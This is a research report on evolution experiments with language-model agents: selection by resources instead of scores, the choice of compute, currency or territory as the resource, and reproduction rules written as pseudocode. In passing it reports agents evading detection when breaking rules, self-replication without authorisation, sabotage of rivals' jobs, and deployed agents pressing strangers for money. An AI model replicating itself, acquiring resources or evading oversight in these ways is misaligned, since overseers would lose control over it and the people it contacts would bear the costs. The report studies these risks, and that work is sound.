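# Tying reproduction to resources in evolution experiments with AI agents

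## Selecting agents by what they win instead of how they score

An evolution experiment with AI agents is a laboratory version of natural selection. Each agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools, sending messages and using money or computing time. Researchers run a population of agents in rounds, removing some and replacing them with altered copies of others. After enough rounds, most of the population descends from a few early members, and the researchers can compare the descendants' behaviour with the founders'.

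Copying becomes evolution by natural selection under three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction). These conditions don't require genes, and plain text can meet them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents the same model and the same arithmetic problems, so the agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. When an agent went bankrupt in the simulated market, the researchers removed it, had the model rewrite the prompt of one of the more profitable survivors, and gave the new version to a replacement agent. The prompt served as a genome that mutated each time the model rewrote it.

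### Offspring and scores

In these experiments, the fitness of an agent or variant is the number of offspring it actually leaves relative to the others. Experimenters measure it by counting offspring afterward. A fitness function, despite its similar name, is a score that the experimenter computes for each agent and uses to decide which agents to copy.

*The variability of evolvability*, a study of simulated evolution, gives separate names to an individual's score and its number of offspring. Its algorithm ranks 1,000 individuals by score, or "task fitness", and keeps the top 100. Each of these produces nine offspring, its "reproductive fitness", which brings the total back to 1,000. The best individual and the hundredth best have different scores but leave the same number of offspring that generation, while the 101st leaves none, even if its score is only slightly lower.

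Implicit selection doesn't use a score. Agents must use up a limited resource to stay active and to copy themselves. Those that get enough of it persist, and the rest die out. How much of the resource a birth takes, and which agent receives that amount, are separate design choices. The research platform Avida works largely this way. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes how self-copying programs in Avida compete for computer memory and processor time, and the program that copies itself fastest under the prevailing conditions comes to dominate the population.

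### The argument over selfish AI

The difference between the two methods matters most for a hypothesis about where competition between AI systems leads. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because less altruistic agents will outcompete them. His first premise is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, with altruism confined to limited situations. His second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and states under competitive pressure adopt whichever agents work best and copy their rivals' successful designs. Part of his reasoning is that an agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything an agent under "never break the law" can do, and can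 also break the law when it won't be detected. When that gives it an advantage, it does better than the more constrained agent and its design spreads.

In this report, selfish behaviour is behaviour that raises the actor's fitness and lowers that of others, whatever the actor intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself, and Hendrycks points out that this requires no malice from the lion.

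Hendrycks's wording is a little looser. He describes the actor as gaining "often at the expense of others", and by "others" he mostly means people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes this explicit by defining selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A simulated population usually contains no humans, so the losers in an experiment are other agents. Researchers can therefore observe behaviour related to what Hendrycks warns about, but not the same behaviour.

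Behaviour is cooperative if it raises the fitness of others and is selected at least partly for that effect. Suppose an agent spends computing time repairing a tool that its neighbours use, and the neighbours, now better off, send it paid work in return. The repair is cooperative because the habit spreads partly through its benefit to the neighbours. An agent whose discarded notes happen to help its neighbours is not cooperating, because it would discard them even if no one read them.

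Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat the conditions as a minimum and hold that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. They argue that AI development is far less Darwinian than evolution in the wild, because developers borrow features from one another's systems, which tangles the lines of descent, and engineers with some foresight choose the variants. They compare it instead to domestication, in which breeders can run a ruthless contest and end up with docile animals because they select for docility. They still agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs reproduced without human supervision, the competition among them could gravely endanger human societies. In a Quillette article,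 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a "proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures", in silicon as much as in carbon.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar distinction in the journal PNAS in April 2026. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with his own "domestication" and "going feral". The disagreement is therefore largely about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Boudry argued in a PNAS commentary that the three had overstated its nearness.

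In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluators can judge a very complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that current systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders judged animals by outward traits for millennia. He also objected to the talk of deceptive AI, arguing that a moth's misleading wing pattern exists because it helped the moth's ancestors to reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

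The two camps disagree less on policy. The three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and Boudry endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but hard to base governance on until someone can measure when a deployment has become evolvable enough to warrant controls.

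Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao raise a different objection in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". They accept the danger but argue that selfishness does not explain it. One result from Pilgrim and colleagues shows how evolution can do damage without selfishness. In one of their markets, agents paid a unit of currency for every token (a fragment of a word) they wrote and paid nothing for wrong answers. Over 25 rounds, the population's accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a control run, where agents were removed and parents chosen at random, accuracy ended at 67%. The researchers liken the outcome to the selfish behaviour Hendrycks describes, but it does not meet the definition above, because the useless answers harmed whoever was buying them and not the other agents.

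### Why a task score cannot test the hypothesis

Much of this dispute is about what would happen if copying depended on success in open competition, and researchers can build a small world in which it does. Safety researchers call such a system a model organism of misalignment. They build it to show a suspected failure under controlled conditions, much as medical researchers breed mice with a disease to study it. (An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not want.) For the Hendrycks hypothesis, the organism is a whole population, and the suspected failure is the spread of selfish variants. Microbiologists have long worked this way with bacteria, and Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment that ran for 10,000 generations as a precedent.

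The most convenient design, in which the experimenter gives the agents problems, scores them and copies the best, cannot test the hypothesis. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents works on its own set of programming problems and the experimenter copies the top 100. An agent that solves more problems doesn't change the problems or scores of the others, and no agent can give another anything that would raise its score. A variant disposed to steal, hoard or share therefore leaves as many copies as an otherwise identical variant without that disposition. If no selfish agents appeared after a thousand generations, that would be no evidence against Hendrycks, because selfishness could not have helped an agent leave more copies. If some did appear, the cause would have to be chance, or a link between selfishness and whatever raises the score.

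Behavior is selfish only if the loss to others comes from what the actor does to them, for instance by emptying a store they would have drawn on. A high scorer also harms another agent by pushing it out of the top 100, but in a population of fixed size every improvement does this, even getting better at arithmetic. A definition of selfishness that included this kind of harm would cover every improvement and be useless.

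Experimenters can also score a contest instead of a solo task. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved pairs of simulated creatures that fought for possession of a cube. Because the score rewarded possession, the evolution of good grabbers is weak evidence about whether competition produces grabbing when the score doesn't reward it. When agents need a limited resource to survive, such as computing time, the experimenter doesn't have to specify how they get it. An agent might take it from others, earn it, trade for it or use less, and the experimenter can watch which of these habits spreads.

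Replacing the score with money is not enough to let theft or generosity evolve. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, every agent received 100 units of currency for each answer, right or wrong, from an unlimited supply, and agents could neither trade nor communicate. No agent's income depended on what another did, so neither behaviour could evolve. The researchers designed it this way to rule out strategising and collusion. A test of selfishness needs a resource that several agents draw on or can pass between them. It also matters whether the total is fixed or agents can increase it together.

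### Rules in place of a score

Researchers in artificial life, which tries to reproduce lifelike processes in software, raised a broader objection to fitness functions long before language models existed. Taylor (2014) notes in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that they have often described avoiding an explicit fitness function as key to open-ended evolution, and cites a 1988 work by Norman Packard as an example. The evolutionary biologist Tom Ray wrote in 1991 that organisms under a preset function "are not free to invent their own fitness functions", and that evolution can then find nothing the programmer did not already have in mind.

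Ray's own system, Tierra, began with a single hand-written program that copied itself into empty computer memory. Copies made further copies, with occasional random errors, and once the memory was full the system removed older programs to make room. Adami, in *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems*, worked out what fitness amounts to in such a world. Let α be the number of copies that a program completes in one sweep, a sweep being one round in which every program gets a slice of processor time. If the memory holds n programs and the average of α is ⟨α⟩, each sweep produces ⟨α⟩n births. Every birth removes the program at the head of a queue, and a newborn joins at the back, so a program survives for n births, or 1/⟨α⟩ sweeps. Its lifetime number of offspring d is therefore

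d = α / ⟨α⟩

An average program leaves one offspring. A program that copies itself twice as fast as the average leaves two, until its descendants raise the average. No one computes d to decide which programs reproduce.

Tierra's programs evolved in ways that no one had specified. Predictably, they came to copy themselves more quickly, but short parasites also appeared that could reproduce only with the help of longer host programs. Resistant hosts followed, as did programs that exploited the parasites. These results partly support Ray's argument. But each run eventually reached a state in which only neutral variants arose, and Taylor points out that the parasites depended on particular features of Tierra's programming language, which let one program search for and run a neighbour's code. Interactions that the language did not support could not evolve.

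The designer therefore still influenced selection. Taylor reports Thomas Miconi's claim that some part of reproduction will always be the programmer's work, and thinks the extent depends on how a virtual world represents the boundary between organism and environment. Adami puts "natural" in quotation marks when he describes selection in Tierra, because the user specifies the environment that dictates it. He considers the distinction between "internal" and "external" selection more accurate. The removal queue supports his point, since a user can reward a program for any task by moving it back from the head of the queue. Avida's users have gone further, and one study of the evolution of complex features supplied nine rewards that were progressively harder to earn.

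An experiment with language models can select agents both by resources and by score. In the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, an agent dies when its balance falls below zero, which is implicit selection. But the parent of its replacement is chosen at random from the five survivors ranked highest by profit per round. The researchers call the design "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function".

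An experimenter who replaces the score with rules for income, births and transfers has still written a selection regime, and any finding about selfishness holds for that regime. The same experiment shows how much the rules can matter. Its other market used the same model and starting prompt, but charged nothing for tokens and fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Accuracy there rose from 37% to 94%.

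## Choosing compute, currency or territory as the resource

An experimenter who gives up the score must choose what the agents compete for instead. In this report, a resource is anything limited that an agent must hold or spend to survive or reproduce. Computing power, money and space are the usual candidates. The choice determines whether an agent can hoard, give, steal or overuse what its neighbours need. The table gives the usual answers to six questions about each resource, though a designer can change most of these answers by rewriting the rules of the simulated world.

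| Question | Compute | Currency | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total conserved? | No. Agents use it up and more arrives each round | Only in a closed economy. Most experiments create money as wages and destroy it as fees | Yes, if the world has a fixed size |
| Can agents store it? | Not as processor time, which lapses if unused. Yes, as credit | Yes | They can occupy it, but with one agent per cell nobody holds a surplus |
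| Can they give it away? | Only as credit, and only if the rules include transfers | Yes, if the rules allow payments between agents | Rarely. An agent can at most vacate a cell |
| Can they steal it? | Rarely, because the system hands out the shares | Only if an agent can reach another's balance or trick it into paying | Yes, by overwriting or displacing the occupant, unless the system protects it |
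| Does it regrow? | It arrives at a set rate, whatever agents used before | No. Only new income replaces it | Space does not, but food or other resources on it can |
| Can agents keep others out? | Yes, from their own share | From a balance, yes. From jobs open to everyone, no | Only where occupants can defend a cell or the system protects it |

A resource's name doesn't guarantee any of this. Pilgrim and colleagues paid their agents in a currency that agents couldn't transfer to each other, so in that respect it was more like processor time than money.

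### What each property makes possible

Gifts and theft both need a transfer, but allowing gifts doesn't mean allowing theft. In most simulated economies the owner has to issue a payment, so an agent that wants another's money must beg, threaten or deceive. To allow outright theft, a designer has to add an action that lets the taker move the money. An agent may also be able to stop another from earning money without gaining any itself.

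If an agent's unused income expires at the end of each round, it cannot hoard resources that others need, and others have little to steal from it. It also cannot save for anything that takes more than one round's income, possibly including a copy of itself. But allowing storage slows selection, because an agent with large reserves can behave ruinously for many rounds before it dies.

If the total amount of the resource is fixed, any agent's gain must come from other agents or from an unclaimed stock, but if agents can bring in more by working, two of them can gain at the same time.

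A resource that regrows and is open to every agent forms a common pool, which regrows more slowly when overused. For example, ten agents might draw on a stock of 100 units, where whatever they leave grows by a quarter before the next round. If each takes 2 units, 80 remain and the stock returns to 100. If one agent takes 12 while the rest take 2, 70 remain and the next round opens with 87.5. One agent gets the extra 10 units, but all ten share the resulting shortage. If each agent could instead fence off a tenth of the stock, an agent that overused its plot would harm only itself, and restraint would do nothing for its neighbours. Overuse can therefore count as selfish only where agents cannot keep each other out.

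### Compute as energy and as space

Tierra, the world of self-copying programs described in the previous section, uses two kinds of compute as resources. Processor time serves as energy, and a program can neither save its slice of time nor pass it on. Memory serves as living space, and a program has to allocate a block of it for its offspring before it can copy itself. A fast program produces more copies, but they have to fit into a fixed amount of memory.

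Tierra also protects that space. If a program tries to write into memory that belongs to another, the system refuses the instruction and records an error against the program. This is a mild penalty because, as Adami explains, programs with more errors age faster. Tierra's parasites got round the protection because it stopped programs from overwriting a neighbour's code but not from running it. A designer can therefore block one way of taking a resource and leave another open by accident.

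For an agent built on a language model, the natural unit of compute is the token. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made it the basis of a small survival economy. Their agents hold energy, lose some each time they generate tokens, and shut down when the balance reaches zero. Each call to the model costs

C = k · T · S^α

where T is the number of tokens generated, counting the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and S is the size of the model, roughly its number of parameters in billions. The constant k, set to 0.015, converts tokens into energy. The exponent α controls how heavily size weighs, and at the standard setting of 0.5 the cost rises with the square root of size. A response of 2,000 tokens therefore costs a size-4 model 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 energy, and a size-9 model 0.015 × 2,000 × 3 = 90. With α at zero, both would pay 30.

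This world had five agents and ran for 30 rounds. Three agents ran on models of size 4, one on a model of size 8 and one on a model of size 9. Each round offered twelve multiple-choice exam questions as jobs, with rewards of 200, 500 or 800 energy depending on difficulty. An agent that answered wrongly earned nothing and still lost energy for the tokens it used, and agents that solved the same job split the reward. The agents first recommended actions to one another, and then each chose to attempt a job, donate energy or stay idle, which used 10 energy. An agent that had shut down could return only if another agent donated to it. The researchers ran the experiment five times with agents told to maximise their own energy and five times with agents told to maximise the group's total energy.

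When the models were told to look after themselves, the three small ones stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones shut down in every run, the size-8 model after 14 rounds on average and the size-9 model after about five. The small models earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units of energy for each unit they used, compared with 0.55 for the size-8 model and 0.38 for the size-9 model. The extra energy charged for size explains much of this, since no agent shut down when the researchers removed that charge by setting α to zero. But the size-9 model still used more than twice as much energy per round as any of the small ones, because it wrote more.

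Donations depended almost entirely on the instruction. Agents told to maximise their own energy gave nothing in the main experiment, and in two of the variants a single agent donated in about 1% of its actions. Under the group instruction, donations made up 29% of one small model's actions. Nearly all the donations went to the two larger models, which were the group's least efficient earners. The extra energy kept them active longer, but their high energy use consumed it. Donating caused two of the small models to shut down in some runs, although they never did so under the competitive instruction, and no agent earned more energy than it spent.

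In another variant, an agent could spend 10 energy to make one job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only the size-8 model did so, four times across all the runs and only under the competitive instruction. Hansen and colleagues point out that sabotage used up a turn in which the agent could have earned energy. Under the rules, the saboteur also gained no energy from ruining a job and no prize from a rival's shutdown, so the rarity of sabotage is weak evidence that the models were well disposed. They were less restrained in what they recommended. Under the competitive instruction, agents more often steered several others towards the same job while avoiding it themselves, which would have left the others splitting one reward.

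The supply of energy also helps to explain why the agents did each other so little harm. Each round offered twelve jobs, four at each level, worth 6,000 energy in total. In the competitive runs, the five agents together spent about 1,150 a round while all were active. The researchers then halved the number of jobs to create scarcity, but the small models still survived every competitive run, because the six remaining jobs offered 3,000 energy and were enough for five agents that could attempt only one each. An agent was limited much more by its ability to solve a problem without using much energy than by what the others had already taken. An experimenter who wants agents to compete needs to compare the supply with how much the population can take in, because shrinking a plentiful supply may change very little.

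The Energy Society has no births, copies or variants, and each run starts with the same five models, so its results show how those models behave under scarcity and are not evidence about evolution. The results do suggest that if births were added, the cheaper models would probably take over whatever their attitude to the others, because running costs differed so much between models. For a study of selfishness, the safer design gives every agent the same model, as Pilgrim and colleagues did, and varies only the instructions.

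Hansen and colleagues are cautious about their numbers. They ran each setting only five times, which leaves wide margins of error, and they used small models that run on local machines. Wording the instructions differently could also change the behaviour.

### Currency and its price list

When compute is metered, generating a token uses some of it whatever the designer decides, because it takes processor time. With a simulated currency, the designer chooses what earns money and what costs it, and these rules take over much of the role of a fitness function. If the experimenter pays for each correct answer, the payment is close to a score, except that the agent can spend, save or lose it. If agents buy from one another, the buyers' judgement replaces the experimenter's, and an agent can earn a living by being useful to the others or by persuading them that it is.

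Where the money comes from matters as much as the prices. If the experimenter creates new money to pay wages, those wages are an inflow, the amount of resource entering the world each round. When the inflow is unlimited, one agent's pay never reduces another's. If the agents share a fixed fund, they compete for every payment. If they only trade an existing stock of money among themselves, the currency is conserved, and any fee that destroys money slowly uses up the whole population's supply.

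Agents have no reason to limit anything they aren't charged for. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens but not for errors, wrong answers multiplied. The same can happen with harm to other agents. If sending a message is free but reading one uses up tokens, an agent can advertise to the whole population while its neighbours use up their tokens reading, and that habit can spread without anyone having designed a rule for harming others. An experimenter may want this gap so that selfishness can appear, but should know that it is there. Charging the sender and paying the recipient would close it.

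### Agents that pay for their own compute

Some agents outside the laboratory already have to earn money to keep running. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) released six of them onto the ordinary internet, where they could write, publish, make contacts and try to sell things. Each agent started with 600 dollars, and every call to its language model reduced the balance. The researchers treated an empty account as death. The project grew out of an earlier one on whether programs on a blockchain could earn resources and use them to replicate.

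None of the six earned enough to keep going. Early on, the system woke one agent every five minutes, all night, at a few cents each time, so most of that agent's daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. A harder obstacle was that phone checks, tests for human users and unstable logins shut the agents out of many ways to earn. On 9 May the researchers began paying each agent a basic income of 15 dollars a day. An agent first earned money on its own in mid-June, when a stranger bought a book of its essays for 5 dollars, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

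Masumori and colleagues also changed what the agents read about themselves. They removed a default instruction against pursuing self-preservation, replication or the acquisition of resources, and described each agent as artificial life. The agents then became far more active on their own initiative, but the researchers had made other changes too and say they can't separate the causes. They report no attempts at resource capture or harmful escalation, in a deployment where people monitored the agents and could stop any of them. One agent had a near miss as a potential victim, when it accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. In an open world, others may still get an agent's balance by fraud even if no rule allows them to take it.

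OpenLife had no births or selection, but its allowance illustrates how a basic income would weaken selection. An equal allowance that covers everyone's upkeep, the amount an agent must spend each round to stay active, keeps bad earners alive as well as good ones. An experimenter who adds such an allowance to stop a population from dying out also removes most of the selection pressure.

iLands, a commercial platform that opened to the public in July 2026, works on a similar principle at a much larger scale. People use it to create agents with a name, a personality and a memory, and each agent has a balance of tokens that falls as it acts. These are units of account and not fragments of text. According to a statement by the founder, Kaixin Tang, which the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) reposted in September, 1,000 of them stand for roughly a dollar of computing. A new agent receives between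 3,000 and 10,000 and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so the opening grant lasts between two and six weeks. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", from which it can return. At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in that state, and Tang wrote that the company was covering much of the cost of running them.

Many of the agents looked for work. Nature reported on 25 September that they were writing to scientists to ask for data, collaboration and money, and Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that the philosopher Jeff Sebo received more than 50 messages in one week. An agent offered the AI researcher Toby Walsh a portrait for 20 dollars and explained, according to Inc. Russia, that the money would help it survive. A few such approaches earned money. After the philosopher Henry Shevlin published an email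 from an agent called Pip, strangers gave it 20 dollars for a job and 50 dollars to describe what being an AI agent is like, according to Newmoney, which relied on the platform's account. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* (2026) lists other earnings, including 25 dollars for a researched history of a railway tunnel. At Tang's exchange rate and the average rate of spending, 25 dollars would keep an agent going for more than three months. OpenLife's agents would have used it up in under two days, so low upkeep makes self-support much more realistic on iLands.

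As the emails show, an agent pays for the computing it needs to write a message but not for the time of the person who reads it. Infobae's *Agentes de inteligencia artificial vinculados a iLands mandan correos e intentan cobrar* (2026) reports that Tang apologised, that the company had found no sign of direct instructions or deliberate orchestration by people, and that it added an unsubscribe button. The button lets recipients refuse further mail, but the agent still pays nothing for the time they spend on the first message.

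iLands resembles natural selection less than talk of survival suggests. Users still buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia, so an agent probably has the best chance of staying active if its owner likes it. An agent that runs out of tokens goes to sleep but is not removed. Users design the new agents, and prosperous agents do not fill the platform with copies of themselves. The number of active agents fell from more than 81,000 in late September to 77,508 on 23 October, but such changes reflect how many people want an agent more than which behaviours succeed.

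### Territory and what lies on it

Space is the oldest of the three resources in artificial life. In the game Core War, players write programs that invade a computer's memory and try to take it over, and the best way to win turned out to be writing programs that copied themselves. In 1989, Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory built an enclosed world for such programs. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* explains that evolution got nowhere there because programs had no defence against being overwritten when their neighbours copied themselves, and the populations quickly died. Tierra, which had protected memory, did not collapse in this way. If resources are too easy to take, a population can therefore die out before any variant has time to spread, and the researcher would learn nothing about selfishness except that unlimited capture is unstable.

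Avida gives each program a cell on a grid whose edges join up, and a program's offspring usually land nearby. Once the grid is full, each newborn replaces another program, which dies. Programs compete severely for space, but they interact in almost no other way. They get extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers from their surroundings, and in the standard version the numbers never run out. A program that can perform a difficult operation therefore leaves just as much for its neighbours to work on, and harms them only by copying itself faster and filling more cells. Adami remarks that the system has virtually no coevolution, meaning that the programs adapt to their surroundings and hardly at all to each other. He counts this as an advantage for clean experiments, but it makes the standard version poorly suited to studying theft or generosity.

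Adami proposed changing this by tying each task to a resource that can run out. For example, a program would earn its bonus for the operation AND only if resource A were present, and performing the operation would use up some of A. Resource B would go with the operation NOR, and C with XOR. The experimenter would spread the resources unevenly over the grid and renew them at a limited rate. Unlike in the standard version, a neighbour could then use up what a program needs. Adami expected specialists to evolve in different regions, along with strategies against starvation.

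He also suggested letting each task convert a resource instead of consuming it, so that AND turns A into B, NOR turns B into C, and XOR turns C back into A. A single program might then evolve all three operations and produce the resources it uses. Alternatively, colonies might form where the regions meet, with each member living on what another produces. Such a colony would not necessarily be cooperative, because a program that turns A into B for the processor time may help its neighbours only by accident. He proposed these experiments, but the paper reports no results from them.

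Flow-Lenia simulates soft, creature-like patterns that drift across a grid, and its rules move matter between neighbouring cells without creating or destroying any. A pattern can therefore grow only by gathering matter from elsewhere. If that matter was loose, other patterns lose only the chance to collect it, but if it belonged to another pattern, the growth directly harms that pattern. Experimenters cannot tell from conservation alone which of these happened, so their analysis has to record where the matter came from.

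### Which resource suits a study of selfishness

Currency is probably the best starting point. Every gift, wage, theft and fraud passes through accounts in a single unit, so the experimenter can see who gained, who lost and how much. Together with offspring counts, these records provide nearly everything needed to identify selfish behaviour. Agents can store money, which makes it worth taking, and they can earn it, so they can survive without taking it from others. The weakness is that the designer sets the prices and can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it, so readers have good reason to ask whether the agents became selfish or the result came from the prices alone.

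Compute is a less arbitrary choice. Agents outside the laboratory already need it to run, so findings about agents competing for compute apply more directly to them. But selection on compute favours small models and short answers from the beginning, and the savings from these may be so large that they hide differences in how agents treat each other. Raw processor time is also hard to steal. Both problems shrink if all the agents run on the same model and hold their compute as transferable credit, which in effect makes it a currency that agents spend according to how much processing they use.

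Territory has the opposite problem, because every birth on a full grid kills a neighbour. A selfish act and an ordinary improvement therefore look the same in the offspring counts, as they do when the best 100 scorers replace the rest. The experimenter can tell them apart by giving agents a choice, such as gathering resources from an empty cell or attacking the occupant of a full one. According to Masumori and colleagues, language-model agents in an earlier simulation on such a landscape sometimes attacked competitors when resources were scarce. The advantage of territory is that agents repeatedly meet the same few others, many of them relatives, and are affected themselves when they overuse a local stock.

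A designer can combine these resources. For example, agents might earn currency for work, pay for upkeep based on the tokens they generate, and need a vacant place in a limited population before they can be copied. A selfish variant could then gain by taking other agents' money or by removing an agent to free a place, so experimenters need to record both to know which it did.

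## Turning resources into offspring

A reproduction rule converts the resources that agents hold or earn into births and deaths. Two experiments with the same currency, jobs and prices can favour opposite behaviour if one copies the richest agents at the end and the other lets agents buy copies of themselves during the run. Four basic rules cover most of the possibilities, and they differ in how much control the experimenter has over which agents reproduce. In the pseudocode for each, an "altered copy" is a copy with whatever variation the experiment uses, such as a rewritten prompt.

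### Copying the richest

```
give all 20 agents the same starting balance
run 50 rounds of earning and spending
sort the agents by balance, richest first
keep the top 4 as parents
make 5 altered copies of each parent
replace the whole population with the 20 copies
```

This is selection by score, with the bank balance as the score. The experimenter decides how many parents there are, how many children each has and when to check the balances. Only the balance on that day counts, so an agent that was richest for 49 rounds and lost its savings in the last leaves no copies.

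Copying a small top share also favours gambling on rare large wins, while copying a larger share favours avoiding ruin. Suppose ten agents play safe and always finish with 100 credits, while the other ten gamble, finishing with 200 credits three times in ten and with nothing otherwise. The gamblers average only 60 credits, but those who win finish ahead of every safe agent, so gamblers fill 2.8 of the four places on average. If the experimenter copied the top 16 instead, all ten safe agents would nearly always become parents, along with only six gamblers.

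### Copying in proportion to earnings

```
record what each agent earned this generation
repeat 20 times:
    draw a parent, with chance = its earnings / everyone's earnings
    make one altered copy of it
replace the whole population with the 20 copies
```

Under this rule, an agent's number of offspring depends on how fast it earns, not on savings from earlier generations. An agent that earns twice as much as another leaves twice as many offspring on average, and there is no cut-off that a lucky win could help it clear. If the gamblers and safe agents competed under this rule, the gamblers would produce about 35% of the offspring, close to their average share of the money.

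The experimenter still has to define earnings, and the definition sets the strength of selection. Suppose one agent takes in 16 credits a round, the others take in 15, and all pay 10 for upkeep. If gross income counts, the better earner can expect about 7% more children. If income after upkeep counts, it has 6 credits and the others have 5, so it can expect 20% more.

### Replacing the bankrupt

```
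each round:
    pay each agent its earnings and charge its costs
    for every agent whose balance falls below zero:
        remove it
        draw a parent from the 5 agents with the highest profit per round
        add an altered copy of that parent, with a fresh starting balance
```

Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market uses this rule: savings keep an agent alive and profit lets it reproduce. An agent with large savings and poor earnings can therefore live for a long time without leaving a copy, and so can a steady earner that always ranks sixth. Ranking by profit per round also favours lucky newcomers, whose averages cover so few rounds that two good ones can put them above an agent that has earned well for fifty.

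The population stays at 20, and an agent can reproduce only after another dies. If no agent goes bankrupt, none reproduces, and evolution stops no matter how much the agents differ.

### Letting agents pay for their children

```
each round:
    share = 300 / number of living agents
    for each agent:
        balance = balance + share - 10
        if balance <= 0: remove the agent
    for each agent with balance >= 100:
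        balance = balance - 50
        add an altered copy with balance 50
```

Under a threshold rule, any agent with enough resources reproduces. The experimenter sets the threshold, the amount of resources a birth uses and the amount the child starts with, but nobody ranks the agents or picks the parents. The population size can change.

The numbers in the pseudocode describe an invented world that later sections reuse. Each round, 300 credits enter it, and the 20 agents split them evenly, so each receives 15. Each agent spends 10 on upkeep and keeps 5. An agent that reaches 100 credits gives 50 of them to a new child. Parent and child then have 50 credits each, and each needs ten rounds to reach 100 and have a child.

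An agent that kept 10 credits a round instead of 5 would have a child every five rounds, so agents that build a surplus faster reproduce more often, provided they stay alive. Suppose that a variant earned the same average of 15 credits a round, but through a one-in-ten chance each round of receiving 150. A newborn with 50 credits can pay for only five rounds without income, so 59% of the variant's children would die before their first payment. Those that were paid early would soon have children of their own, so the variant might still spread, but in a small population its survival would depend heavily on luck.

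### Carrying capacity and collapse

As the population grows, each agent's share of the 300 credits shrinks. With N agents alive, each receives 300/N, and the average agent breaks even when this equals its upkeep. The number of agents at that point is the carrying capacity:

N = inflow / upkeep = 300 / 10 = 30

This formula doesn't include the reproduction threshold or the amount of resources each birth uses. They affect how quickly the population approaches 30 and whether it dies out on the way.

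The population dies out if all 20 agents start with 50 credits. Each agent gains 5 credits a round, so all of them reach 100 in round 10 and have a child. The world now has 40 agents with 50 credits each. Each receives 7.5 credits a round and pays 10, so its credits run out after 20 rounds, and all 40 agents die in round 30. Their savings had kept ten more agents alive than the inflow could support. Because the balances were identical, no agent died early enough to leave more credits for the rest.

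Different starting balances prevent this. Suppose the agents start with 31, 33, 35 and so on up to 69 credits, for the same total of 1,000. The three richest reach the threshold in round 7. Each birth reduces everyone's income, so the remaining agents approach the threshold more and more slowly. The last birth comes in round 20 and brings the population to 30.

| End of round | Agents alive, equal start | Agents alive, staggered start |
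|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | 23 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 |
| 15 | 40 | 29 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 |

Very small differences in balance let the population survive, but its evolutionary progress is lost. If the balances run from 50 to 53.8 in steps of 0.2, all 20 agents have their first child in round 10, and in round 30 all 20 children die together with the poorest founder. The other 19 founders have between 0.2 and 3.8 credits left, and their income immediately doubles. They recover, but every altered copy is dead, so the experiment is back at its first generation.

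The staggered population has a different problem. At 30 agents, each agent's income equals its upkeep, so balances stop changing and there are no more births or deaths. Selection resumes only when agents differ. If one agent had an upkeep of 9, it would gain a credit a round while the others' balances stayed the same, and eventually it would have a child. With 31 agents, each would receive about 9.68 credits. The parent and the child, which inherits the lower upkeep, would keep gaining, and the other 29 would lose about a third of a credit every round until they began to die. An experimenter can also keep births and deaths going by giving agents a maximum age.

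Some simulations stabilise the population by changing how much energy creatures use. Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger built in the early 1990s, is a simulated landscape where creatures controlled by small neural networks eat, mate and fight. According to *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), the program gradually makes all behaviour use more energy as the population nears its upper limit. As the population falls towards its minimum, the program makes behaviour use less energy and may also extend the creatures' lives. These low-population measures sustain populations that can't support themselves, so an experimenter who uses them should record when they take effect.

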